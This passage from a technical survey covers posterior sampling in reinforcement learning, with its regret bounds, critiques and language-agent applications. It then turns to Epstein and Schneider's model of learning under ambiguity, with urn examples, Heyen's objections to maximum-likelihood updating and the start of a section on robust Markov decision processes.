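| Loop (optimum 400) | Semi-uniform Q-learning | 337 | 392 | 399.4 |
| | Heuristic dynamic programming | 314 | 376 | 394 |
| | Posterior sampling | 377 | 397.5 | 399.5 |
| Maze (optimum about 1860–1900) | Semi-uniform Q-learning | 655 | 1135 | 1147 |
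| | Heuristic dynamic programming | 1508 | 1800 | 1856 |
| | Posterior sampling | 750 | 1763 | 1864 |

In Chain, Q-learning settled for the action that usually gives a small reward of 2. Always taking that action earns about 1,600 in 1,000 steps. Posterior sampling came close to the optimum by phase 2. In Maze, it earned only half as much as the heuristic method in phase 1, but by phase 8 the two earned nearly the same. The slow start is likely due to the number of unknowns. With 264 states and four actions, almost any drawn model will overestimate the value of some action that the agent has hardly tried, which leads the agent to try it.

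These comparisons have some weaknesses. Strens told the agent which squares of the maze adjoin each other, to simplify the posterior, and took the results for three other methods from an earlier paper. The prior also suited Chain, where every action has only two possible next states, because it allowed each action at most one possible next state beyond those already seen. This may partly explain why posterior sampling did so much better in its first 1,000 steps than BEETLE did with 40 unknowns.

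### Drawing several models at once

Strens also proposed drawing several models and combining them by averaging, voting or taking the maximum. Suppose the agent in the two-arm problem draws the unknown arm's payoff three times, getting 0.7 or 0.2 with equal probability each time, and compares the result with the safe arm's 0.5.

| Rule for combining the draws | Draws of 0.7 needed to try the arm | Chance of trying it |
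|---|---|---|
| Average value | Two | 1/2 |
| Vote | Two | 1/2 |
| Maximum value | One | 7/8 |
| Minimum value | Three | 1/8 |

As the number of draws grows, their average approaches 0.45 and the first rule stops trying the arm, much like an agent that plans with the average model. Strens expected averaging and voting to reduce exploration and taking the maximum to increase it. In *A Bayesian Sampling Approach to Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Asmuth, Li and colleagues (2012) turned the maximum into an algorithm called BOSS (Best of Sampled Set), with a rule for when to resample.

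The robust counterpart would take the minimum, rating each action by the least favourable of the drawn models. Strens did not list this option, and in this example it explores least. Risk-averse versions of posterior sampling also move towards caution.

### What the regret guarantees promise

For its first 13 years the algorithm had no guarantee on how much reward an agent loses while learning. The standard measure of that loss is *regret*, the difference between what the best policy for the true model would have earned and what the agent earned. Let $M^*$ be the true model, $V(M^*)$ the most that any policy can expect to earn from it in one trial, and $V^{\pi_k}(M^*)$ what the agent's policy in trial $k$ can expect to earn. *Bayesian regret* over $K$ trials is

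$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(V(M^*)-V^{\pi_k}(M^*)\Big)\right],$$

where the expectation covers the agent's draws, the luck of each trial and also $M^*$ itself, which the prior generates.

Osband and colleagues proved the first bound with a short argument. Given everything the agent has seen, the true model and the drawn model $M_k$ have the same distribution, namely the posterior. The best achievable value is therefore the same on average in both, and the expected regret in trial $k$ equals

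$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(M_k)-V^{\pi_k}(M^*)\big],$$

the difference between what the policy would earn if the drawn model were true and what it really earns. The two-arm problem confirms this for one pull. An agent that knew the truth would earn 0.6 on average, and Thompson sampling earns 0.475, so the regret is 0.125. Half the time the agent draws 0.7 for an arm that really averages 0.45, an overestimate of 0.25. The rest of the time it pulls the safe arm and gets the 0.5 it expects. The average overestimate is again 0.125.

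This is useful because the overestimate depends only on states and actions that the agent visits. It can stay large only while the agent keeps going where its model is poor, and each visit improves the model. For $S$ states, $A$ actions, trials of $H$ steps and $T$ steps in total, with rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is

$$O\big(HS\sqrt{AT\log(SAT)}\big).$$

After $n$ visits to a state-action pair, the estimated transition probabilities are off by about $\sqrt{S/n}$ in total. Each error reduces the reward by at most about $H$ times its size, and adding these losses over all visits gives the rest of the bound. The $\sqrt{T}$ factor matters most because, ignoring logarithms, four times as many steps only doubles the bound, so the average loss per step tends to zero.

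The bound shows how regret grows but is a poor estimate of its size. In *RiverSwim*, a six-state problem where the agent must swim against a current to reach the larger reward, posterior sampling had a total regret of about 69 over 10,000 steps with 20-step trials. The full expression in the proof comes to about 318,000, far above the maximum possible regret of 10,000. On the same problem, UCRL2, an algorithm with similar guarantees, had a regret of 1,260.

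UCRL2 plans for the most favourable model consistent with the data. This principle, *optimism in the face of uncertainty*, is the reverse of maxmin. In *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, Osband and Van Roy (2016) attribute UCRL2's weaker results to how it builds its set of plausible models. It sets limits separately for each state and action, so the most favourable model is optimistic about all of them at once. A model drawn from the posterior is usually too optimistic about some and too pessimistic about others.

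The tutorial reports the same effect in a problem where 100 items out of 1,000 are recommended. Over 20,000 rounds, a standard optimistic rule had a regret of 1,223, and Thompson sampling had 72. Tuning the degree of optimism by simulation reduced the rule's regret to 115. With 10 items out of 50, however, the tuned rule had lower regret than Thompson sampling (160 versus 183).

Osband and Van Roy also proved a tighter bound of $H\sqrt{SAT}$, up to logarithmic factors. For 100 states, this is ten times smaller than the 2013 bound. The proof requires an independent Dirichlet prior for each state-action pair. They tested the method on rows of up to 100 states, where the average reward is positive only if the agent moves right at every step. The method found the best policy in all ten runs at every length.

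### An average over the prior

Bayesian regret is an average over the prior, so these bounds may not hold in each possible environment. If the prior gives the true model a probability of 0.01, a bound of $R$ on Bayesian regret guarantees only that the expected regret in that model is at most $100R$. A bound that holds for every model implies the same bound on Bayesian regret. The average is a fair summary of what to expect for someone who trusts the prior, but not for someone facing ambiguity, who doubts the probabilities used to compute it. The bounds also assume that the prior allows for the true model.

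*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) makes the same criticism and lists variants that add optimism to obtain guarantees for the worst single environment. Another variant, in *A Provably Efficient Model-Free Posterior Sampling Method for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022), matches the guarantees of optimistic methods across a wide range of settings, but the amount of computation its sampling step needs is unknown.

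*Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Goo and Hong, 2026) removed the restriction on priors for Strens's unmodified algorithm. Goo and Hong proved a bound with leading term $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ over $K$ trials, ignoring logarithms. It holds for any prior, including those in which evidence about one state changes beliefs about others, and even if the transition probabilities differ between steps of a trial. Since $T=HK$, the leading term equals $H\sqrt{SAT}$. The proof was difficult because a drawn model can overstate both the chance of reaching a state and the value of being there, and the two errors are connected. Goo and Hong separated them by comparing both the drawn and the true model with the observed frequencies.

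No algorithm can achieve a lower rate for every prior in that setting, which is what "minimax" means in the title. The result still concerns Bayesian regret and does not imply that the agent is cautious. The full bound also has a second term, of order $S^2AH^2$, which is larger than the leading term until $K$ exceeds roughly $S^3AH$. With five states, two actions and ten steps, that threshold is 2,500 trials, ignoring constants and logarithms. The theorem also assumes that the agent can sample the posterior exactly and solve each drawn model exactly.

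### Exploring too long, or in the wrong place

Critics say that posterior sampling explores too much. Osband and colleagues themselves note that it is neither Bayes-optimal nor an approximation to the Bayes-optimal policy. It does not account for how many trials remain. With three pulls in the two-arm problem, Thompson sampling earns 1.469 on average, compared with 1.5 for never exploring and 1.533 for the Bayes-optimal plan. In a similar example from the tutorial, a gambler at a slot machine with more arms than he has time to try should settle for a good arm instead of continuing to search for the best.

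Over longer periods, posterior sampling can waste steps on poor routes. In *VariBAD*, Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019) tested agents in a grid with a hidden goal, using trials of 15 steps. The Bayes-optimal agent searches the possible squares in order, and from the second trial it does as well as an agent that knows the goal. Posterior sampling picks one possible square, takes the shortest route there, then picks another, often crossing squares it has already checked. It needed six trials to reach the same level.

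Another example in the tutorial includes an action that is informative but never best. One of $k$ ordinary actions gives a reward of 1 and the others give nothing. An extra action gives a reward of at most 1/2, but the amount reveals which ordinary action is the good one. Thompson sampling never takes the extra action, because it is not the best choice in any model the agent could draw. With 100 ordinary actions, the agent needs 50.5 tries on average to find the good one, whereas taking the extra action once would identify it.

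The amount of reward lost this way varies. The BAMCP planner described earlier, from Guez, Silver and Dayan's (2012) *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, earned 387.6 on Loop in 1,000 steps. Strens's method earned 377 and the optimum is 400, so BAMCP recovered nearly half of the shortfall. Guez, Silver and Dayan criticize BOSS and its successors, which combine several draws optimistically, for over-exploring.

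Under probability matching, the chance of taking an action also doesn't depend on the size of the stakes. Suppose an action gains 1 if a hypothesis is true and loses 100 if it is false, and the agent gives the hypothesis a probability of 0.05. An agent that averages over the hypotheses would refuse the action, but one that samples takes it in one trial out of 20, losing an average of 4.75 per trial until its beliefs change. The regret bounds still hold because rewards are bounded and every trial starts afresh, which limits the damage from a mistake to one trial. They are of little use where a mistake is irreversible.

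### Larger problems

Many problems have too many states to count transitions one by one. *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (2026) proves that regret per step still tends to zero in continuous, unbounded state spaces when the agent represents its beliefs about the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a distribution over smooth functions. Agrawal, Agrawal and Azati (2025), in *Q-learning with Posterior Sampling*, do not use a model. Their agent keeps a normal distribution for the value of each action and samples from it. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret bound is $H^2\sqrt{SAT}$, which is $H$ times the best possible.

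Solving the drawn model can also be a serious obstacle at this scale. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (2020) unexpectedly found that Thompson sampling did worse than optimism in continuous control. The agent's policies did badly even in the drawn model because the planner could not solve the task there, which ruled out the explanation that the policies worked only in that model. The theoretical guarantees do not cover this kind of planning failure.

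Language models offer a way to apply posterior sampling where nobody can write down the posterior. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* uses them to implement the algorithm for tasks described in ordinary language, and its agents explored well where other recent designs for language agents did not. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) presents the design as a reusable template and points to its success in Wordle, a game of guessing a hidden five-letter word from clues about earlier guesses. Exact posterior sampling in Wordle always guesses a word that could still be the answer, so it would never guess a word it has ruled out to test several letters at once, as experienced players sometimes do.

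## Learning with sets of priors and sets of likelihoods: Epstein and Schneider's account

Planning over beliefs and posterior sampling both start from a single prior and assume that each model gives every observation one probability. Epstein and Schneider relax both assumptions in *Learning Under Ambiguity*. Their agent may hold several priors. It may also doubt that the link between the fixed facts of its environment and what it observes stays the same from period to period. They use three variations on Ellsberg's urns to argue that Bayesian learners are "implausibly ambitious about what they can learn in complicated environments".

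### Three ways to fill an urn

Each urn holds five balls, black or white. A fair coin settles the colour of one of them, the *coin ball*, and the agent never sees the toss. Every period the agent draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back. The difference lies in the other four balls:

- **Known odds.** Two of the four are black and two are white. This is the five-ball urn from the opening section.
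- **One ambiguous urn.** The agent knows only that the four include at least one ball of each colour, so one, two or three of them are black. The urn never changes.
- **Changing urns.** The coin ball keeps its colour, but a new administrator replaces the other four before every draw. No administrator knows what earlier ones did or which balls came out, and the only rule is again at least one ball of each colour.

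Before any draw, the ambiguous urn and the changing urns look alike, so the agent should be indifferent between them. It should prefer known odds to either, whichever colour it bets on, as most of Ellsberg's respondents did. After one black draw from each, a second bet on black should look better in the ambiguous urn than in the changing ones, because the next draw comes from the same urn. After a very long sample, the ambiguous urn should be as attractive as a known-odds urn with the same record, since the agent has in effect learned its contents. The changing urns should stay less attractive however long the sample. Epstein and Schneider offer these rankings as intuitions and did not test them experimentally.

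A Bayesian agent cannot produce all of them. Suppose it thinks the four balls are equally likely to include one, two or three black ones. With changing urns, it averages over these mixes afresh each period, so it behaves the same way as it does with known odds. With the single ambiguous urn, one black draw raises its probability of another to 0.573, compared with 0.52 for known odds, so it now prefers to bet on black in the ambiguous urn. Other weights would change these numbers but, as with Ellsberg's urns, could not make the agent prefer known odds for both colours.

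### Why some unknowns go into the parameter and others into the likelihood

In the model, a parameter $\theta$, drawn from a set $\Theta$ of possible values, represents what the agent regards as constant and hopes to learn. A set of priors $\mathcal{M}_0$ represents the agent's initial beliefs about $\theta$. Each likelihood $\ell$ in a set $\mathcal{L}$ specifies one admissible way that the probability of an observation depends on $\theta$, and any $\ell$ may apply in any period.

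For the changing urns, $\theta$ is the colour of the coin ball, and the coin toss gives a single prior of one half. Let $\lambda$ be the number of black balls among the other four. The chance of drawing black is $(\lambda+1)/5$ if the coin ball is black and $\lambda/5$ if it is white, so each $\lambda$ from 1 to 3 gives a different likelihood. If the agent is unsure of the number, $\lambda$ is the expected number and need not be whole. For the single ambiguous urn, $\theta$ is the share of black balls in the whole urn. The chance of drawing black is then $\theta$, so there is only one likelihood, but each belief about $\lambda$ gives a different prior. The agent's ignorance about the four balls is therefore represented by the set of priors when the balls stay the same and by the set of likelihoods when they change.

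The agent can learn about the coin ball because it affects every draw, but it has no basis for using past draws to learn about the other contents of future urns. If it treated the contents of each new urn as an unknown parameter, every draw would add a new unknown, and past draws would bear on future urns only if the agent had some belief about how the administrators' choices are related. It has no information about that. It does know that the same limits apply every time, which is why $\mathcal{L}$ depends on neither the date nor the history.

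A Bayesian can also model an environment that keeps changing, for instance with a hidden state that occasionally switches, but the agent must then know the probabilities of a switch, whereas Epstein and Schneider's agent knows only their range. Epstein and Schneider acknowledge that their theory does not explain how an agent decides which features to treat as learnable. The modeller decides this in advance, as does a Bayesian modeller, who treats all features as learnable.

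### Testing theories with hindsight

To explain a sample $s_1,\dots,s_t$, the agent needs a prior $\mu_0$ and a likelihood for each past period. Epstein and Schneider call this combination a *theory*. The probability it gives to the sample is

$$D(\mu_0,\ell_1,\dots,\ell_t)=\sum_\theta \mu_0(\theta)\prod_{j=1}^{t}\ell_j(s_j\mid\theta).$$

The agent keeps every theory whose $D$ is at least $\alpha$ times the maximum, where the *re-evaluation parameter* $\alpha$ is greater than 0 and at most 1. It then applies Bayes' rule to these theories to get a set of posteriors $\mathcal{M}_t^\alpha$. At $\alpha=1$ the agent keeps only the best-fitting theories, and when $\alpha$ is near 0 it keeps almost all of them. The agent repeats the test from scratch after each observation, so a theory it dropped earlier can return.

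For the next observation, the agent combines every surviving posterior with every likelihood:

$$\mathcal{P}_t=\Big\{\sum_\theta \mu_t(\theta)\,\ell(\cdot\mid\theta)\;:\;\mu_t\in\mathcal{M}_t^\alpha,\ \ell\in\mathcal{L}\Big\}.$$

In Epstein and Schneider's account, the agent may decide from the data that certain mixes were unlikely in earlier urns, but that is no reason to exclude them from the next one.

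The agent values a plan $c$ by working with the worst of these one-step-ahead beliefs at every date:

$$U_t(c)=\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_t}\mathbb{E}_p\big[u(c_t)+\gamma\,U_{t+1}(c)\big].$$

The agent takes the minimum one step at a time, so its plans remain consistent over time. This consistency follows from a property called rectangularity. With only one prior and one likelihood, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian.

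Classical statistics offers some guidance on choosing $\alpha$. If every prior in the set puts all its probability on a single parameter value, the agent's rule matches a standard likelihood-ratio test with a critical value of $-2\log\alpha$. A test at the 5 per cent level corresponds to $\alpha$ of about 0.15, and one at 2.5 per cent to about 0.08. Epstein and Schneider use these values for an investor learning about stock returns.

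### The lowest chance of black in each urn

To evaluate a bet on black, the cautious agent uses the lowest probability of black that it considers possible. Suppose it allows every mix of the four unknown balls, and $\alpha$ is small enough that one draw rules nothing out.

Before any draw, the worst mix has one black ball among the four. Adding the coin ball gives an average of 1.5 black balls out of five, so the lowest probability of drawing black is 0.30 for both the ambiguous urn and the changing urns.

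Now a black ball comes out. In the single ambiguous urn, a given $\lambda$ implies that the next ball is black with probability

$$\frac{(\lambda+1)^2+\lambda^2}{5(2\lambda+1)},$$

which is 0.333 when $\lambda$ is 1, 0.52 when it is 2 and 0.714 when it is 3. The lowest is 0.333.

With changing urns, the agent can make one pessimistic assumption about the past and a different one about the future. After the black draw, the coin ball is black with probability $(\lambda+1)/(2\lambda+1)$. This probability is lowest, at 4/7, if three of the first urn's other four balls were black, because a black draw from such an urn is weak evidence about the coin ball. But the next urn may have only one black ball among its four, so the lowest probability of another black draw is $(1+\tfrac47)/5=0.314$. With a single urn, the agent cannot combine these assumptions, because the same four balls are there for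 both draws.

After a long sample in which 60 per cent of the draws are black, an agent facing known odds concludes that the coin ball is black, which makes three of the five balls black. The agent with the ambiguous urn reaches the same total. An agent facing changing urns also concludes that the coin ball is black, but the next urn may contain only one other black ball, so the lowest probability of drawing black is 2/5.

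| Lowest probability of black | Before any draw | After one black draw | After a long sample, 60 per cent black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known odds | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| One ambiguous urn | 0.30 | 0.333 | 0.60 |
| Changing urns | 0.30 | 0.314 | 0.40 |

These values give the rankings that Epstein and Schneider wanted. Bets on white rank in the same order after one black draw, with lowest probabilities of 0.48, 0.286 and 0.267.

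How small does $\alpha$ have to be for one draw to rule nothing out? A theory with $\lambda$ black balls among the four gives a first black draw a probability of $(2\lambda+1)/10$. That is 0.3 for the least successful theory and 0.7 for the most successful, a ratio of 3/7. The agent therefore drops no prior if $\alpha$ is at most 3/7, or about 0.43. (The paper's appendix prints the threshold as 3/4, but the inequality from which it follows gives 3/7.)

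In the long run $\alpha$ does have to be positive. An agent with $\alpha=0$ would never abandon the belief that the ambiguous urn has one black ball among the four. This belief allows at most two black balls in five, which is the closest it can come to a sample that is 60 per cent black, so the lowest probability of black would stay at 0.40. With changing urns it would be 0.20, because the agent could keep believing that the coin ball is white and that every past urn had three black balls among the other four.

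### How more data can widen the agent's beliefs

With changing urns, the agent starts with no ambiguity about the coin ball, which is black with probability one half. After one black draw, that probability lies between 4/7 and 2/3, depending on what else was in the urn. The draw is informative about the coin ball, but it also creates ambiguity because the agent can interpret it in several ways.

More draws at first make this worse. Each black draw multiplies the odds that the coin ball is black by a factor between 4/3 and 2, and each white draw by a factor between 1/2 and 3/4. If the agent kept every theory, a sample with 60 per cent black would have the following effect:

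| Draws | Black draws | Lowest probability that the coin ball is black | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 12 | 0.11 | over 0.99 |

Without the test, the agent would end up with no idea of the coin ball's colour. The test prevents this because the extreme theories require an increasingly unlikely history. The highest probabilities in the table come from the theory that every urn had just one black ball among the four, although 60 per cent of the draws were black. The likelihood of this theory is 9 per cent of the best theory's after five draws and about 0.02 per cent after twenty.

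The value of $\alpha$ determines when the agent rejects such theories. In Epstein and Schneider's calculations, an agent with $\alpha=0.1$ puts the probability of a black coin ball between 0.4 and 0.8 after five draws. With $\alpha=0.001$, the interval is wider after twenty draws than after five, and narrows only in larger samples. In another of their samples, the interval narrows over a run of mostly black draws, then widens after a single surprising white ball.

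### What the agent learns in the end

Epstein and Schneider's main result, Theorem 1, describes the limit of this process. Let $\varphi(s)$ be the long-run share of observation $s$. For each parameter value, let the agent choose with hindsight the likelihood that best explains each kind of observation, and measure the fit by

$$H(\theta)=\max_{(\ell_s)}\sum_s \varphi(s)\log \ell_s(s\mid\theta).$$

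The theorem applies when there are finitely many parameter values and these conditions hold:

- The share of each observation settles down to a limit.
- One parameter value, $\theta^*$, has a higher $H$ than all the others.
- At least one prior gives $\theta^*$ a positive probability.
- There is a positive number $\kappa$ such that every prior gives $\theta^*$ a probability of either zero or at least $\kappa$.

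Then every posterior that survives the test converges to certainty that the parameter is $\theta^*$, all at a common rate. The set of beliefs about the next observation converges to the set of likelihoods at $\theta^*$, so the agent learns the parameter but still faces ambiguity about the next observation. With changing urns and a mostly black sample, the chance that the next ball is black lies between 0.4 and 0.8, and further draws do not narrow this range.

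The last condition rules out priors that give the right answer a positive but arbitrarily small probability. The full set of priors for the single ambiguous urn contains such priors, so the theorem does not strictly cover that case. The conclusion still holds because any positive $\alpha$ eventually eliminates priors that put too little weight on the best-fitting composition.

$H$ is easy to calculate for changing urns. The best explanation of a black draw is an urn with three black balls among the four, and the best explanation of a white draw is an urn with one. A black draw then has probability 4/5 if the coin ball is black and 3/5 if it is white, while a white draw has probability 3/5 if the coin ball is black and 4/5 if it is white. Each black draw therefore favours a black coin ball by a factor of 4/3, and each white draw favours a white one by the same factor. After 60 black and 40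 white draws, the best theory with a black coin ball is $(4/3)^{20}$, or about 315, times as likely as the best one with a white coin ball. The agent settles on whichever colour it has drawn more often, and $\alpha$ affects only how soon. If exactly half the draws are black, the theorem does not determine the outcome.

However, $\theta^*$ is the value that fits best in hindsight, and it may not be the true one. Suppose the coin ball is white and every administrator happens to put in three black balls. The share of black draws is again 60 per cent, and the agent becomes certain that the coin ball is black. It then takes 0.40 as the worst-case probability of drawing black, although the probability would be only 0.20 from an urn with one black ball among the other four.

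No amount of data could correct this, because a black coin ball with two other black balls in every urn produces the same pattern. Epstein and Schneider see that both theories fit a sample with 60 per cent black draws, and they rely on the test to remove the one with a white coin ball. But the two theories give every sample the same probability, so the test removes both. The theories that survive are those in which black draws came from urns with many black balls and white draws from urns with few. This is strange to believe, because the administrators filled each urn before the draw.

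Keeping all the theories does not lead to the truth either. Reshidi, Thereze and Zhang (2025), in *Asymptotic Learning with Ambiguous Information*, studied a cautious agent that is unsure how precise its sources are and never discards a prior. In the long run it holds a continuum of posteriors, each putting all its probability on a different value in an interval. Its estimate is generically wrong, and even slight ambiguity can cause a large error. So when the likelihood is ambiguous, the agent either stays undecided about the parameter or chooses a value by a rule that can pick the wrong one.

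Ambiguity is easier to resolve when there is only one likelihood. Massimo Marinacci showed in 2002 that an agent who repeatedly draws from the same ambiguous urn, with replacement, loses all its ambiguity. Marinacci and Massari (2019), in *Learning from ambiguous and misspecified models*, restate the result and explain why it holds. If every prior gives the true composition a positive probability, the evidence eventually outweighs the differences between the priors. In one of their examples, an urn holds three balls, either one or two of them white, and two priors put the probability of two white balls at 1/2 and 3/4. If two thirds of the draws are white, these probabilities rise to 0.94 and 0.98 after 12 draws, and both exceed 0.998 after 30.

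Marinacci's agent keeps and updates every prior, so it does not need to choose an $\alpha$, but it must be sure that it draws from the same urn each time. Epstein and Schneider's theory is for agents that are not sure of this, though even their agent must assume that the coin ball stays the same.

### How readily to discard a prior

With a single likelihood, Epstein and Schneider's test gives an older rule, *maximum-likelihood updating*, at $\alpha=1$ and approaches another, *full Bayesian updating*, as $\alpha$ falls to zero. In full Bayesian updating, the agent applies Bayes' rule to every prior in its set. In maximum-likelihood updating, it first discards all priors except those that gave the observed event the highest probability, then applies Bayes' rule to those that remain.

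Pires (2002), in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, derived full Bayesian updating from a condition on choices. Suppose an agent would be indifferent between a bet and a fixed prize after learning that an event has happened. Before learning whether the event happened, it should also be indifferent between the fixed prize and a deal that gives it the bet if the event happens and the fixed prize if not. Maxmin agents whose priors all give the event a positive probability satisfy this condition exactly when they update every prior. Pires concedes that the rule is extreme, since it keeps priors under which the observed event was very unlikely. The defence is that a cautious agent would not reject a probability distribution unless it were sure the distribution was false.

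In *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed maximum-likelihood rules for sets of priors. By Pires's account of their reasoning, an agent following the rule judges its options as if it would have received the best possible prize had the observed event not happened. The agent chooses as if disappointed that the event happened, which Gilboa and Schmeidler thought suited a pessimist.

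Both rules can fail badly with an urn that holds one black ball, one white ball and a third ball of unknown colour. Suppose the agent starts with every possible prior about the third ball. If it updates all of them, it never learns anything, because the priors that are certain of one colour do not move and the rest still fill the space between them. If it uses maximum likelihood, its beliefs swing between extremes. Heyen (2014), in *Learning under Ambiguity – A Note on the Belief Dynamics of Epstein and Schneider (2007)*, follows such an agent through a few draws. After a white ball, it is certain that the third ball is white. After a white and a black, it has no idea which colour the third ball is. After one more black, it is certain that the third ball is black.

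Heyen's main objection is that discarding priors can make a cautious agent prefer ambiguity. Take two of these three-ball urns. In the risky one, a fair coin decided the colour of the third ball, and in the ambiguous one nobody knows how it came about. Before any draw, the agent values a bet on black at 1/2 in the risky urn and 1/3 in the ambiguous one. Then a black ball comes out of each, and the agent applies the test with $\alpha=4/5$:

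1. In the risky urn, the probability that the third ball is black rises to 2/3, and the bet is now worth $\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac59$. A Bayesian who starts from equal odds values the bet at 5/9 in both urns.
2. In the ambiguous urn, the best-fitting prior is certain that the third ball is black, and gave the draw a probability of 2/3. To survive, a prior must have given it at least $\tfrac45\cdot\tfrac23=\tfrac8{15}$.
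3. The prior with equal odds gave it only 1/2, so the agent drops it. The most pessimistic survivor started with a probability of 3/5 for a black third ball, and Bayes' rule raises that to 3/4.
4. The worst-case value of the bet is therefore $\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac7{12}$, which is more than 5/9.

The agent has received the same evidence about both urns, and now prefers to bet on black in the one it knows less about, though it still prefers the risky urn for a bet on white. The same objection applies to the five-ball urns. If $\alpha$ is above 5/7, one black draw makes a bet on black look better in the ambiguous urn than in the urn with known odds, contrary to the ranking that Epstein and Schneider set out to explain. At $\alpha=4/5$, the bet is worth 0.593 in the ambiguous urn and 0.52 in the urn with known odds. The objection doesn't apply to the changing urns,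 because every likelihood remains possible for the next draw. Their lowest value after one black draw is 0.314 whatever $\alpha$ is.

Heyen (2017), in *Ambiguity aversion under maximum-likelihood updating*, attributes the reversal to how the sets change, not to inconsistency in the agent's plans. An agent can start with a larger set of priors than another agent, and so be more cautious, yet end up without any of the pessimistic posteriors the other still holds. Suppose a second maxmin agent starts with probabilities between 1/4 and 3/4 that the third ball is black. It first values the bet in the ambiguous urn at 5/12, compared with 1/3 for the agent that admits every prior. After one black draw and the same test, the second agent values the bet at 11/21, which is now less than the other agent's 7/12.

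Lowering $\alpha$ solves the problem in the three-ball urn. The equal-odds prior always has at least half the likelihood of the best prior, so the agent keeps it whenever $\alpha$ is 1/2 or less. Heyen argues that no positive $\alpha$ is safe in general, because for each value some larger urn and some run of draws will make the agent discard the prior that weights all compositions equally. But discarding that prior is not enough to reverse the preference, so Heyen's proof does not establish the objection for small values of $\alpha$, though the objection is sound for large ones. In one of Heyen's examples, the urn has six balls, two of unknown color, and $\alpha=1/2$. Four black draws in a row eliminate the equal-weight prior, but another pessimistic prior remains. Under that prior, the next ball is black with probability 0.590, less than the 0.613 for the risky urn.

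Heyen suggests two repairs. One is to declare some priors essential and judge the others against the worst-fitting essential prior instead of the best-fitting prior overall. If the equal-odds prior is essential in the three-ball example, the ambiguous bet is worth 4/9 after the black draw, which is below 5/9. The other repair, which Heyen prefers, is to start with less than the full set of priors and discard none. If every prior gives a black third ball a probability of at least 0.05, ten more black draws than white raise even the lowest probability to 0.98.

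This second repair works well for an urn that stays the same. With changing urns, though, an agent that discards nothing becomes less and less sure of the coin ball, as the 20-draw example showed. Heyen's analysis uses a single likelihood and leaves multiple likelihoods to later work, so it does not remove Epstein and Schneider's reason for introducing the test.

Later rules fill in the middle ground differently. Cheng (2019), in *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs*, moves the whole set of priors $C$ part of the way towards $C^*(E)$, the subset that gave the observed event $E$ the highest probability:

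$$C_\beta(E)=\beta\,C^*(E)+(1-\beta)\,C.$$

The agent then applies Bayes' rule to every member of the new set. This is full Bayesian updating at $\beta=0$ and maximum-likelihood updating at $\beta=1$. Cheng derives the rule from axioms and also gives the first characterisation of maximum-likelihood updating for maxmin agents in general. But the rule does not avoid Heyen's reversal. In the three-ball urn, the lowest prior probability of a black third ball becomes $\beta$, so the agent prefers the ambiguous urn after one black draw whenever $\beta$ is above 1/2.

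Cheng also shows how much can depend on the choice of rule. In one example from the economics of persuasion, a sender gains by giving a receiver deliberately ambiguous information if the receiver uses full Bayesian updating. If the receiver leans even slightly towards maximum likelihood, the sender does worse than with unambiguous information. Cheng then builds a different scheme in which each message has the same overall probability under every possible interpretation. The receiver therefore has no reason to discard any interpretation, and the sender gains under every version of the rule.

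*Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) studies a similar condition, under which all the priors in a set imply the same distribution of data. Any observation is then equally likely under every prior, so the agent has no reason based on likelihood to discard any of them, and the dispute over how many to discard does not arise.

Other proposals change what the agent compares. In *Updating Confidence in Beliefs* (Hill, 2019), the agent keeps the conditional beliefs it is most confident in and gives up those it is less confident in. Full Bayesian and maximum-likelihood updating are special cases. In *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating*, the agent has one benchmark prior and revises it within a set of plausible priors when news arrives. *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and nonvanishing ambiguity* uses a different plausibility test, under which ambiguity can persist even with a single fixed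 urn. *Improving Robust Decisions with Data* (2023) extends Epstein and Schneider's setting and proposes new rules for revising the set. It assesses these rules by the decisions they lead to as well as by what the agent learns.

### A model without a representation theorem

In 2003 Epstein and Schneider published axioms for the general framework of maximising the worst case step by step, but the learning model, with its sets of priors and likelihoods and its test, has no such axioms. A Bayesian can appeal to a theorem by Bruno de Finetti. If the agent thinks any rearrangement of a sequence of observations is as probable as the original, its beliefs must take the form of a prior over a fixed parameter and a single likelihood. Epstein and Schneider admit that they have no counterpart of this result for their model.

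Their defence is that the theorem gives less support than it seems to. It establishes that a Bayesian has some prior and likelihood, but not which ones, so in practice the modeller picks a pair that looks reasonable. If plausibility is the real standard, they argue, a set of likelihoods does better than a single one in a poorly understood environment. This is a fair answer to doubts about using sets at all, but it is less helpful for deciding how wide to make $\mathcal{L}$ or what value to give $\alpha$. Those choices matter because the agent's worst case depends on the width of $\mathcal{L}$ and, as Heyen's urns show, its attitude to ambiguity can depend on $\alpha$.

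## Planning backward against the worst model: rectangularity and robust Markov decision processes

Epstein and Schneider's learner takes its minimum one step ahead and does so again at each date. Taking the minimum once, over complete plans, before anything happens would be simpler, but a cautious agent may then draw up a plan and later refuse to carry it out. A Bayesian agent does not have this problem. The first point of dispute between the two approaches is whether a worst-case planner can avoid it, and what it must give up to do so.

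### A plan the agent will not keep

Besides the two urns, Ellsberg described a single urn in which a third of the balls are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but on black or yellow than on red or yellow. The second pair of bets is the first pair with a prize for yellow added to both, so these preferences break the sure-thing principle.

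A maxmin agent makes the same choices. Suppose a winning bet is worth 1 and the agent considers every mix possible, so the probability of black can be anywhere from 0 to 2/3. A bet on black or yellow is worth 2/3 whatever the mix, while a bet on red or yellow is worth only 1/3, because there may be no yellow balls.

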